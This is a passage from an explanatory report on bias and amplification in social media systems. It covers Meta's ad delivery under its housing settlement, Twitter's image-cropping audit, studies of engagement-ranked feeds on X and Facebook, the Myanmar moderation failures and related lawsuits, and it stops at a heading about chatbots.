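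The researchers didn't know Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads for which the system was on. This tends to make those ads look close to target. The test shows convincingly that the system delivered different ads to similar audiences, but not that these audiences matched the eligible population.

Along with the improvement, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average when Meta's system was on, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons using the hair-care ad, the ad reached fewer people in both groups. The researchers also tested an alternative that splits an advertiser's budget. It reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost less.

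The targets also left room for evasion. An ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has zero variance by gender, because the formula counts impressions rather than people. Meta could choose which ads would miss the target. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions, so a platform that exempted its biggest campaigns could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The rules allowed this, but Imana and colleagues do not show that Meta did it.

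Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it had much less effect. The hair-care ad's audience was 60% to 65% Black without the system, 43% to 44% Black when the ad was labelled as a housing ad, and 55% to 60% Black when it was labelled as a job or credit ad.

The settlement was due to expire on 27 June 2026, four years after the court approved it. The U.S. Department of Justice said in January 2023 that court oversight would last until then. Unless the parties or the court extended the settlement, Meta no longer has to run the system or report on it under its terms, although US fair-housing law still applies. As of late 2026, it is unclear whether Meta still uses the system, or with what targets.

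### European rulings on job ads

Imana and colleagues note that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch found skewed job ads among European users in 2020. In 2025, two European equality bodies ruled against Meta.

On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook reinforced gender stereotypes by showing ads for "typically female professions" mainly to women. Dotto, in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, reports that the institute thought Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm. A Dutch women's rights foundation had brought the case with the campaign group Global Witness, according to MediaLaws.

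Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion on 10 October. The Defender recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to say how it would do so. Meta replied that it disagreed and was considering its options, according to a fuller copy of the story on LexisNexis.

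In rulings that are not court judgments, both bodies found indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. Such a finding concerns the outcome, so it doesn't require proof of whether the algorithm copied users' behaviour or exaggerated it.

### Twitter's cropping tool

Twitter's case is easier to examine because the company audited its own model and published the code. Three of its researchers, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), explain in *Image Cropping on Twitter* how the tool cut large pictures down to previews. A model scored each point on a grid for saliency, meaning how much people tend to look at it, and the tool cropped the picture around the highest-scoring point. Twitter had trained the model on three public datasets that record where people looked in images.

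In September 2020, users posted pictures of two people for which the preview showed only the person with lighter skin. Others complained that the tool cropped photos of women to show their bodies instead of their heads.

For the audit, Yee and colleagues sorted photographs of celebrities into four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They joined two photographs from different groups side by side and recorded which person the model chose, repeating this 10,000 times for each pair of groups. An unbiased model would choose each group half the time. This model chose white women over Black men 63.5% of the time. It generally favoured women over men and, less strongly, white people over Black people.

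The racial gap depended partly on how the researchers combined the photographs. When the model scored each picture separately, it favoured Black men over white men, and it favoured white women over Black women by a smaller margin. It still favoured women over men. One possible reason for the racial gap is that many of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. When a Twitter user informally tested the model with white backgrounds, it favoured Black faces. Yee and colleagues regard this explanation as speculative.

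As in the ad auctions, choosing only the highest score probably amplified any bias in the scores, and everyone who posted the same picture got the same preview. The audit calls this amplification "argmax bias" but does not measure it.

The audit also did not test whether the eye-tracking data was biased. If the people in those datasets looked more at lighter faces, the model may have copied their bias; otherwise, training created the model's bias. Unlike Facebook's advertising data, these datasets are public, so outsiders could check if enough of the pictures show people from different groups together.

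There was less evidence for the complaint about women's bodies. Among 100 photographs of women and 100 of men, chosen because they were likely to show the whole body, the tool missed the head in at most three photographs of each group. In those cases, it usually focused on something like the number on a sports shirt.

But Yee and colleagues argue that equal figures would not have made the tool acceptable. People who see a woman's body without her head don't know that a number in the picture led the model to crop it that way, and may see it as another example of women being objectified. The meaning of a crop also depends on context that the model can't take into account. Showing only one of two people in the preview means something different if the post is about software engineers than if it is about criminals. The tool was also designed as if every picture had a best crop, which took the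 decision away from the person who posted it.

Picking the crop at random, with better odds for higher-scoring points, would have reduced the amplification, but it would also have made previews unpredictable and still left users without a choice. Twitter had promised in October 2020 to rely less on the model. It tested previews without the model on a small group of users in March 2021 and released them to everyone that May.

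## What do feeds ranked by engagement amplify, and whom does this disadvantage?

Ranking a feed by predicted engagement clearly changes what people see. On Twitter, which became X in 2023, ranking showed users angrier and more partisan political posts than a chronological feed did. There is less evidence that ranking changes people's beliefs, and the results differ between platforms and between kinds of belief. The claim that ranking treats groups unfairly has the least support, partly because most studies compared only political groups.

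Most of this research measures amplification against a chronological feed rather than a model's training data. A chronological feed shows recent posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. A post is amplified if it is more likely to appear in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. This comparison can show how ranking changes a feed, but not whether the model exaggerated a pattern in users' behaviour or merely copied it.

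### How a post gets its score

The platform predicts how likely a user is to respond to a post in various ways. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of a response × predicted probability of that response)

In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of response to a post, including replying, reposting and lingering on it for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. The company chooses how much weight each prediction gets. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) report in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

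Suppose the system must choose between two posts for one user. The first explains the local school budget, and the second mocks the party the user votes for. In a survey, the user says they would rather see the first. The numbers below are invented, except for the weight of 27.

| Response | Weight | Budget post | Attack post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 10% | 2% |
| Repost | 2 | 2% | 1% |
| Reply | 27 | 0.5% | 3% |
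| **Score** | | **0.275** | **0.85** |

The attack post ranks well above the budget post, and replies account for 0.81 of its 0.85 points. If a reply counted no more than a like, the budget post would lead by 0.145 to 0.07. The attack post moves ahead only when a reply is worth more than four likes. The predictions could be perfectly accurate under either weighting. The problem is that the formula counts an angry reply as a sign that the user wants more of the same.

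Platforms have a commercial reason to rank feeds by engagement. Cunningham writes in *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) that users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently spend more time on a platform than users with chronological feeds, and are substantially more likely to keep using it in the long run.

### Which political posts gain

The largest study of political amplification used a control group that Twitter created in 2016, when it introduced its ranking algorithm but kept a random group of users on a chronological feed. Huszár and colleagues compared how far political messages spread in this group and among users with ranked feeds. The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds* puts the control group at 11.6 million users and the comparison sample at 46.5 million. Only about two million of the control accounts were active.

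Scimex's *Twitter algorithms amplify right-wing politics* describes a seven-country study, which found that Twitter's algorithm amplified right-wing parties significantly more than left-wing ones. In the United States, the algorithm also favoured right-leaning news media. The study found no evidence that it amplified the far left or far right more than the mainstream.

That last result seems to conflict with the common complaint that social media has amplified a small number of extreme voices who dominate discussion, as the psychologist Jay Van Bavel argues in *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (2026). Both could be right, since a few people can dominate a platform by posting constantly, even if the ranking gives each of their posts no special advantage.

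Random assignment makes Huszár and colleagues' comparison unusually strong. Most other studies compare two feeds for the same person, whose choice of accounts to follow may already reflect years of algorithmic suggestions. But the experiment can't show why the right gained. Right-wing posts may have drawn more responses, or more of the responses that Twitter weighted heavily.

A similar tilt appeared after Elon Musk bought Twitter. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that several hundred US users would have seen in each kind of feed (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026).

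| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| From liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones, but liberal posts were still almost twice as common in the ranked feed. The baseline matters here too, because someone who compared that feed with an even split would conclude that X favoured liberals. The largest political change was that news organisations lost more than half of their share of the feed, with liberal and conservative outlets losing about the same proportion.

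A platform can favour one side overall while showing many users more of their own side. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, found that Twitter amplified far-left accounts by 21.8% for far-left participants who followed them. This estimate is based on only 51 participants, and its margin of error runs from 5% to 43%. Gauthier and colleagues also found that X promoted activists from a user's own side more than activists from the other side.

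### Hostile posts that users don't ask for

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's algorithm gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US Twitter users and collected the top ten posts from each person's ranked feed and the top ten from a chronological one. Participants then rated all the posts, with both feeds mixed together in random order.

The posts in the ranked feed were more partisan and more hostile towards the other political side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political posts. After reading them, participants felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08).

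Participants were slightly more likely to want posts like those in the ranked feed (by 0.06 standard deviations). But for political posts, they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations. The evidence that engagement ranking goes against users' wishes is therefore specific to political posts. Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, but the rise in partisanship and hostility was significant for both left-leaning and right-leaning users.

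Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten posts each user most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked feed. But almost all the improvement came from removing posts by the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement-ranked feed.

The posts in this feed came from a pool of only about 20, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. A platform could draw on many more, perhaps including civil posts from the other side. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted posts by favoring the less hostile ones, the feed contained far fewer attacks and did not show users more posts from their own side.

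Platforms can include stated preferences in the ranking formula by predicting how a user would answer a survey question about each post. In the earlier example, suppose the user has an 80% chance of saying yes to the budget post and a 20% chance for the attack. The budget post ranks higher if a predicted "yes" has a weight of about 1 or more, even if replies keep their weight of 27.

Some companies already use surveys this way to a limited extent, but the results aren't always what critics expect. In his essay, also published by the Integrity Institute, Cunningham reports that users often say they feel fairly positive about content that platforms consider sensitive, such as partisan speech. Survey answers are also much rarer than clicks, which makes them harder to predict.

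### Why the feed may suit Democrats less

Epstein and colleagues recorded the feeds of 715 US users of X in September and October 2024, using a browser extension that the participants installed. A language model labelled the posts for 19 values, such as tradition, caring for others and personal achievement, and the researchers compared these labels with what the participants said mattered to them.

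They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. The table shows the average match with users' own values.

| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| From accounts they followed | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Promoted by the ranking | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Promoted by the ranking, second study | −0.20 | 0.04 |
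| They liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| They reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| They replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that roughly matched their values, whichever party they supported. The ranking tended to promote posts that matched those values less well, especially for Democrats. For Republicans this mismatch was close to zero, and in the second study the ranking slightly favored posts that matched their values.

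Epstein and colleagues suspect replies are responsible. Replies made up only 6.8% of users' responses, but X weighted them heavily. If Democrats replied to posts they disagreed with, the system would show them more such posts, which would prompt more replies in a feedback loop.

The evidence for that loop is thin. The analysis of individual behaviour used 961 labelled responses from 149 people, so if 6.8% of those were replies, it included only about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test. A simpler explanation is also possible. The ranking promoted posts about tradition, security and following rules, and demoted posts about caring and concern for everyone. If it did this for all users, the resulting feeds would suit conservatives better regardless of which posts people replied to.

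The 404 Media article *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) went further than the study by describing the promoted posts as "ragebait", meaning posts designed to provoke anger. Epstein and colleagues measured values, and a post about tradition can clash with a reader's priorities without provoking anger.

Better support for the role of replies comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. In an August 2026 post on X quoted by 404 Media, he wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait in the feed. He said that X had responded a month earlier by multiplying that predictor by 15 for friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by "[an] order of magnitude". In the worked example, the change would raise the budget post's score from 0.275 to 2.165 if it came from a friend, well above the attack's 0.85. The figure for the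 reduction in ragebait is Bier's own, but if it is right, the 2024 results no longer describe X's feed.

### Do ranked feeds change beliefs?

During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace some users' ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary of the results, the switch substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

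Critics have questioned the timing of that experiment. Meta took emergency measures around the election to limit misinformation in its ordinary ranked feeds. If those measures worked, the experiment compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed that contained less misinformation than usual, and may have underestimated the effects of the normal algorithm. This affects how well the result generalizes to other periods, but doesn't show that the normal algorithm would have changed anyone's attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues note that any platform can change its algorithm during a study without the researchers knowing.

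Their own experiment on X tested switching from a chronological feed to a ranked one, and the reverse. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the experiment. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. The table shows how much switching feeds changed each outcome, compared with staying on the same feed.

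| Outcome | Switching to the ranked feed (percentage points) | Switching to the chronological feed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

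Only the changes in the first column are statistically significant. An index combining all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction when people switched to the ranked feed, and hardly moved when they left it. Neither switch changed which party people identified with, or how warmly they felt towards the two parties.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to some users who, while using the ranked feed, began to follow conservative activists the algorithm had shown them. Users would still see those accounts in a chronological feed, so turning the ranking off would not undo the effect. The same process could explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on Facebook and Instagram, where users had been seeing ranked feeds for years before the experiment.

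However, the people who switched the ranking on were not typical users. They had earlier chosen the chronological feed over the default, and they were older and more educated than the rest. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the two groups may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how much control they wanted over their feeds. That half of the experiment also included only about 1,200 people. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents. The views of Democrats, whose values the feed matched least in Epstein and colleagues' study, hardly changed.

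Changing only the position of hostile posts in a feed can affect how people feel about the other party. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in X's ranked feed. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this influenced polarisation, whereas replacing the whole feed with a chronological one had not. One possible reason is that a chronological feed changes many things at once, including the amount of news and entertainment, and some of the effects may cancel out. Milli and colleagues add that moving hostile posts down in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts. A platform might therefore be able to show fewer hostile posts without losing much engagement.

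The evidence suggests that social media use has little or no effect on the accuracy of people's factual beliefs. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) combined repeated surveys with records of people's online activity in two studies, one of the 2020 election and one of the COVID-19 pandemic. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a statistically significant decline in Americans' ability to tell true claims from false ones.

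This is evidence against the idea that social media has made its users much more misinformed. It doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because Garrett studied people's use of the platforms and not the order in which posts appeared. It also doesn't contradict the X experiment, because someone can become more worried about immigration, or less sympathetic to Zelensky, without becoming worse at recognising false claims.

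### Effects on what people post

Experiments on readers may miss a slower effect of ranking. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people learn from engagement ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to read. A short experiment could therefore find no change in readers' beliefs even if ranking had made the whole platform worse.

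Suppose a fifth of politicians' posts are attacks, and an attack draws twice as much engagement as any other post. Each month, politicians match the share of attacks in their posts to the share of engagement that attacks drew the month before. The share of attacks rises to 33% after one month and 50% after two. Researchers then give some users a chronological feed, in which 50% of politicians' posts are attacks. Other users keep a ranked feed, which doubles the odds that a politician's post is an attack and so raises the share to 67%. The researchers measure a difference of 17 points, which leaves out the earlier rise from 20% to 50% because that rise affected both feeds.

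Milli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their study. If users have learned to write the kind of posts the algorithm promotes, the chronological feed also contains more of them, so the comparison understates the algorithm's long-term effect.

Some evidence suggests that politicians have an incentive to post attacks and uncivil content. Petrova (2026), in *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds*, reports on an analysis of millions of posts by members of the US Congress, in which partisan attacks drew far more engagement than posts about legislative achievements. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, US politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention.

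It is harder to show that ranking is the cause. Attacks might attract more replies and shares in a chronological feed too, and politicians also respond to donors, journalists and rivals. Changing the feeds of a few thousand readers can't show whether ranking is responsible, because the people who post still have almost the same incentives. A change to a whole platform's ranking, such as Facebook's in 2018, is a better opportunity to study this, although other events at the time can make the results hard to interpret.

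### Who loses from the ranking?

Ranking can disadvantage the people who write posts, the people who read them or the people the posts are about. Left-wing politicians on Twitter gained less reach than right-wing ones, and news organisations on X lost much of theirs. Both are biases, but calling them unfair requires a further argument. A party whose posts interest more people will gain from almost any ranking that responds to interest. A chronological feed isn't neutral either, because it favours accounts that post often.

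The case for unfairness to readers is somewhat stronger. If X's ranking matched Democrats' values less well than Republicans', it served one group of users worse than another, as a speech-recognition product does when it makes more errors for non-native speakers. But a closer match with a user's values does not necessarily make a feed better, because some of the posts that lowered the match may have been worth reading. Epstein told 404 Media that a feed containing only posts aligned with a user's values would be a "scary and dark reality".

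The targets of hostile posts have no say in the ranking. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by what readers said they wanted, readers saw fewer attacks on their own side but about the same number on their opponents. Ranking by stated preferences can therefore make a feed more pleasant for the reader without protecting the people under attack.

This research covers race and religion much less than political party. Agan and colleagues, cited by Milli and colleagues, found that ranking by engagement on Facebook showed users more posts from people of their own race or religion than ranking by stated preferences did. Ranking by engagement could therefore reduce a minority's reach even if every group favours its own posts equally.

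Suppose 80% of a platform's users belong to one group and 20% to another, and everyone posts and reads equally often. If ranking ignored group membership, the minority's posts would receive 20% of all views. If the ranking instead gives posts from a reader's own group 1.25 times the weight of other posts, the minority's posts make up 16.7% of what majority readers see and 23.8% of what minority readers see. Because most readers belong to the majority, the minority's overall share falls to 18.1%. The minority loses almost a tenth of its views, while the majority gains about 2%.

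The loss on a real platform would depend on who follows whom and how strongly the ranking favours posts from a reader's own group. To measure it, researchers would need to know which groups both authors and readers belong to. Outsiders would often have to infer this, as with Facebook's job ads.

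## Why did the harms of social media come to light only after launch?

Social media companies could not have measured every harm before launch, because some harms depended on how people would respond to the product. They could have found others with tests they did not run. And the companies' staff already knew about some of the harms that surprised the public.

A company can run an audit like Twitter's of its cropping tool before launch, because it needs only a finished model and some labelled photographs. It is much harder to predict how politicians will write once a new ranking formula rewards different posts. Facebook's 2018 ranking change and its failures in Myanmar are unusually well documented, partly because a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed a large collection of internal documents in 2021.

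### The 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that interacting with other people was better for users' well-being than passively watching videos. The company also had a commercial motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared users might eventually leave.

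Facebook designed the new measure in just over a month, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful, and studied experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments. The main weights at launch were:

| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
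| "Significant" comment, message or reshare (roughly, five or more different words) | 30 |

The company could then multiply the total by 0.5 if the two people were only members of the same group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers.

Suppose a family photo gets 100 likes and five long comments from friends, for a score of 100 + 150 = 250 points. A political attack gets 20 likes, 40 angry reactions and 30 long comments, all from strangers. The formula discounts strangers' interactions by 70%, but the attack still scores higher than the photo, with (20 + 200 + 900) × 0.3 = 336 points.

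There had been some warning about reshares in the survey. Many users placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw resharing as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends. The formula still gave each reshare 5 or 30 points.

By the company's own measures, the change mostly worked. It slowed the decline in comments, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved.

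### What staff reported, and what the company changed

In surveys in the summer of 2018, months after the change, many users said their feeds had got worse. That autumn, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his company's most divisive posts were spreading furthest. BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change, so Peretti was not neutral. But an internal Facebook memo that November found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the problem extended to other popular publishers.

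In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that political parties were adapting to the new ranking too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of it. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement, and parties in Taiwan and India had similar complaints.

Facebook ran three tests on samples of users before launch, but experiments on a small share of readers can hardly detect a change in what parties post. The general risk was easier to foresee. In 2017, Facebook began to give emoji reactions five times the weight of a like, and The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* describes an employee's early warning that this could fill feeds with more controversial posts than agreeable ones.

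Staff proposed several fixes, including a change to the part of the formula that favoured posts likely to attract comments and reshares as they passed down a long chain of users.

| Proposed fix | What Facebook did |
|---|---|
| Reduce the boost for long chains of sharing, on civic and health topics | Adopted it in spring 2020 |
| Extend this to other topics worldwide | Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but not to launching it if it materially reduced "meaningful social interactions" |
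| Reduce the weight of the angry reaction | Cut it from 5 points to 1.5, then planned a cut to zero for about October 2020 |
| Rely less on predicted comments and shares for political posts | Announced in August 2021 that it was gradually expanding tests |

Zuckerberg's response to the wider fix is the clearest example here of the company knowing about a harm before the public did. Early tests had shown that the narrower version of the fix reduced the spread of false content. An internal memo recorded his position in April 2020, and the public learned of it 17 months later.

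Facebook disputed the larger accusation. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. A spokeswoman told Metz that the change was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already taken likes, comments and shares into account.

The documents show that Facebook's ranking gave publishers and parties an incentive to be negative, and that some of them said they had responded to it. This is a narrower claim than that Facebook made politics angrier. A party that blames an algorithm for its attacks may also be excusing its own choice. Insults and threats on Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% over 15 months, according to a security firm that Hagey and Horwitz cite, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. The conflict could explain much of the rise.

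### Few moderators who could read Burmese

The same reaction could also mean different things in different countries. In December 2019, a Facebook employee pointed out that people in Myanmar regard a "haha" reaction to a serious post as an insult, although it earned as many points as any other reaction. By then, Facebook had faced public criticism over Myanmar for more than a year.

The Rohingya are a mainly Muslim minority in Myanmar, a mostly Buddhist country. From August 2017, Myanmar's security forces killed thousands of them, committed mass rape and burned hundreds of villages. Over 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. Hatred of the Rohingya had been spreading on Facebook for years.

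Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) describes how quickly Facebook had grown there. Only 1.1% of the population used the internet in 2012. After the government opened the phone market to competition in 2013, the price of a SIM card fell from over $200 to as little as $2, and phone companies let customers use Facebook without paying for data. Many people used no site other than Facebook.

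Moderation did not keep up. The table combines Reuters' figures with later ones from Facebook and its consultants, and the last column is calculated from both sets.

| Date | Active users in Myanmar | Reviewers of Burmese posts | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 7.3 million | About 4 | 1.8 million |
| June 2018 | 18 million | About 60, at an outside contractor | 300,000 |
| November 2018 | About 20 million | 99 | 200,000 |

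In 2014, Facebook had only one reviewer who spoke Burmese. The form for reporting a post was in English, which most people in Myanmar don't speak. Automated detection worked poorly because most people typed Burmese in a font system called Zawgyi instead of the international standard. One post used an anti-Muslim slur for a group and called for all its members to be killed. Facebook's translation tool turned it into a sentence about a rainbow.

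Facebook could have found these faults early by giving its staff and software a sample of Burmese posts to assess. It also received repeated warnings. In November 2013, a documentary film-maker met one of its vice-presidents to describe the problem. In July 2014, riots killed two people in Mandalay after a false rape accusation spread on Facebook and elsewhere, and the government briefly blocked the site. In 2015, a researcher and a technology entrepreneur each gave a talk on the subject at Facebook's headquarters. Facebook told Reuters in 2018 that it had been "too slow to respond".

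One early remedy may have backfired because of how Facebook ranked posts. The company released stickers that users could put on hateful posts to promote peace. *The Social Atrocity* (Amnesty International, 2022) cites an activist involved in the campaign, who said that the algorithm counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post and showed the post to more people. This is one person's account, but it fits a formula that counts responses regardless of their meaning.

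### The investigations and Facebook's response

In March 2018, the chair of a UN fact-finding mission said that social media had played a "determining role" in the conflict, according to Time. The mission was more cautious in its report to the UN Human Rights Council that August. It called the role of social media significant and Facebook's response "slow and ineffective", but said the extent to which posts had led to violence still needed independent investigation. It also regretted that Facebook could not provide data on hate speech for individual countries.

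Facebook commissioned and paid for its own assessment from BSR, a non-profit organisation that advises companies, but BSR kept editorial control. For the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), BSR consulted about 60 people and interviewed Facebook staff. BSR stressed that a minority of users were exploiting the platform, that many people in Myanmar were new to the internet, and that Facebook could not solve the problem alone. It also recommended that Facebook research how hate speech spread in Myanmar, a basic question that was still unanswered a year after the atrocities.

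In the company's reply, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), Facebook policy manager Warofka accepted that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) calls BSR's report "anodyne" and suggests that news outlets treated it as a confession partly because of Warofka's note.

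By then, Facebook had removed accounts belonging to senior military figures and hired most of the new reviewers. It also said its automated systems found 63% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before any user reported it, up from 13% at the end of 2017. That percentage leaves out the hate speech Facebook missed. According to an estimate in an internal document from July 2019, quoted by Amnesty International, the company acted on only about 2% of hate speech across the whole platform.

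Recent results are mixed. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) followed 232 hateful posts, more than half of them about the Rohingya. Within a month, 57% had disappeared, though some users may have deleted their own posts. The researchers reported the other 100 and appealed every rejection, but 84 stayed up. The sample is not representative, and it leaves out the most dangerous posts because the researchers reported those immediately.

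In January 2025, Meta announced that it would focus automated moderation on illegal and severe content. Its worldwide removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025. Some of that drop may come from fewer mistaken removals, which was Meta's stated aim. Human Rights Myanmar does not claim that the new policy caused the results it reported.

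### How much of the violence can Facebook explain?

The persecution of the Rohingya is much older than Facebook. Myanmar had increasingly excluded them from the nation since the 1960s. In 2012, when hardly anyone in the country was online, clashes in Rakhine State killed scores of people and drove 140,000 from their homes. The army led the attacks in 2017, although some civilians joined in.

Growth in users also accounts for part of the increase in hateful posts. Facebook had about two and a half times as many users in Myanmar in June 2018 as in 2015, so the number of hateful posts would have risen by about the same factor even if the average user's behavior had not changed.

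Some of the hatred was organised propaganda. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by the IIMM, the UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar, examined 43 Facebook pages from the second half of 2017. It found thousands of hateful posts and concluded that the pages formed a single network with clear ties to the military. Users who followed such pages could have seen their posts even if the ranking had not promoted them.

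Amnesty International nevertheless concludes that Facebook's algorithms actively promoted hatred and contributed substantially to the atrocities. It cites internal research from 2016 that found "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism. This is good evidence that Facebook knew of the risk before the violence, but weaker evidence of what happened in Myanmar, because the research concerns the company's systems in general.

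A direct test would compare how many people saw hateful posts in ranked feeds with how many would have seen them in chronological ones. Without that comparison, the size of the algorithm's contribution is unknown. The case that Facebook neglected moderation doesn't depend on the size of that contribution, because Facebook was responsible for enforcing its own rules regardless of how the posts reached people.

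### Why the usual tests missed these harms

Averages can hide harm to a small group. Myanmar's 18 million users were about 0.8% of Facebook's 2.2 billion in 2018. If exposure to hate speech had been equal everywhere and a ranking change had then doubled it only in Myanmar, the worldwide average would have risen by just 0.8%, which is easy to overlook. A post may also target people who don't use the platform, whom surveys of users would miss.

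How quickly a company notices and fixes a problem also depends on which outcomes it watches. By April 2018, Facebook had noticed that the new ranking was reducing daily use among Android users in India, and by the end of September it was using a different mix of posts in 11 countries. The fix for civic and health content took until 2020. Engagement is easier to measure than hostility, which may explain some of the delay.

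Each language needs its own reviewers, detection software and reporting forms, and in smaller languages these serve fewer people than in English. A company that spends in proportion to its users or revenue will therefore protect speakers of smaller languages less well, even if it doesn't intend to treat them differently.

Outsiders can't easily measure how a feed's ranking formula affects what people see, because nobody sees the feed they would have had under another formula. Human Rights Myanmar spent months trying to measure whether algorithms were amplifying hatred, but gave up because the platforms did not release enough data. Problems with photo cropping and ad delivery were easier to detect, since a Twitter user could see a badly cropped photo immediately and researchers could test ad delivery by buying ads.

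### Lawsuits and appeals

Courts can force companies to disclose documents, but lawsuits in the United States have had different outcomes. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. The judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury thought Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. Meta filed a notice of appeal that July. The verdict supports the view that companies can disregard harms to their users, but it does not concern bias between groups.

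A group of US states has also sued Meta over social media addiction. Meta said the states' demands would exceed $1.4 trillion. On 10 August 2026, a federal appeals court rejected Meta's attempt to stop the case, and Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026) reported that the trial was due to begin on 19 August.

Rohingya refugees have had less success. Two women sued Meta, alleging that its algorithms had promoted hatred of their community. In April 2026, the same appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case under Section 230, a US law that largely protects platforms from liability for what users post (Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Spared From Suit Alleging It Spurred Myanmar Violence* (2026)). The women asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June. The ruling rested on legal immunity, so it did not settle whether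 Facebook's algorithms had contributed to the violence in Myanmar.

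## Do chatbots repeat the pattern of social media?

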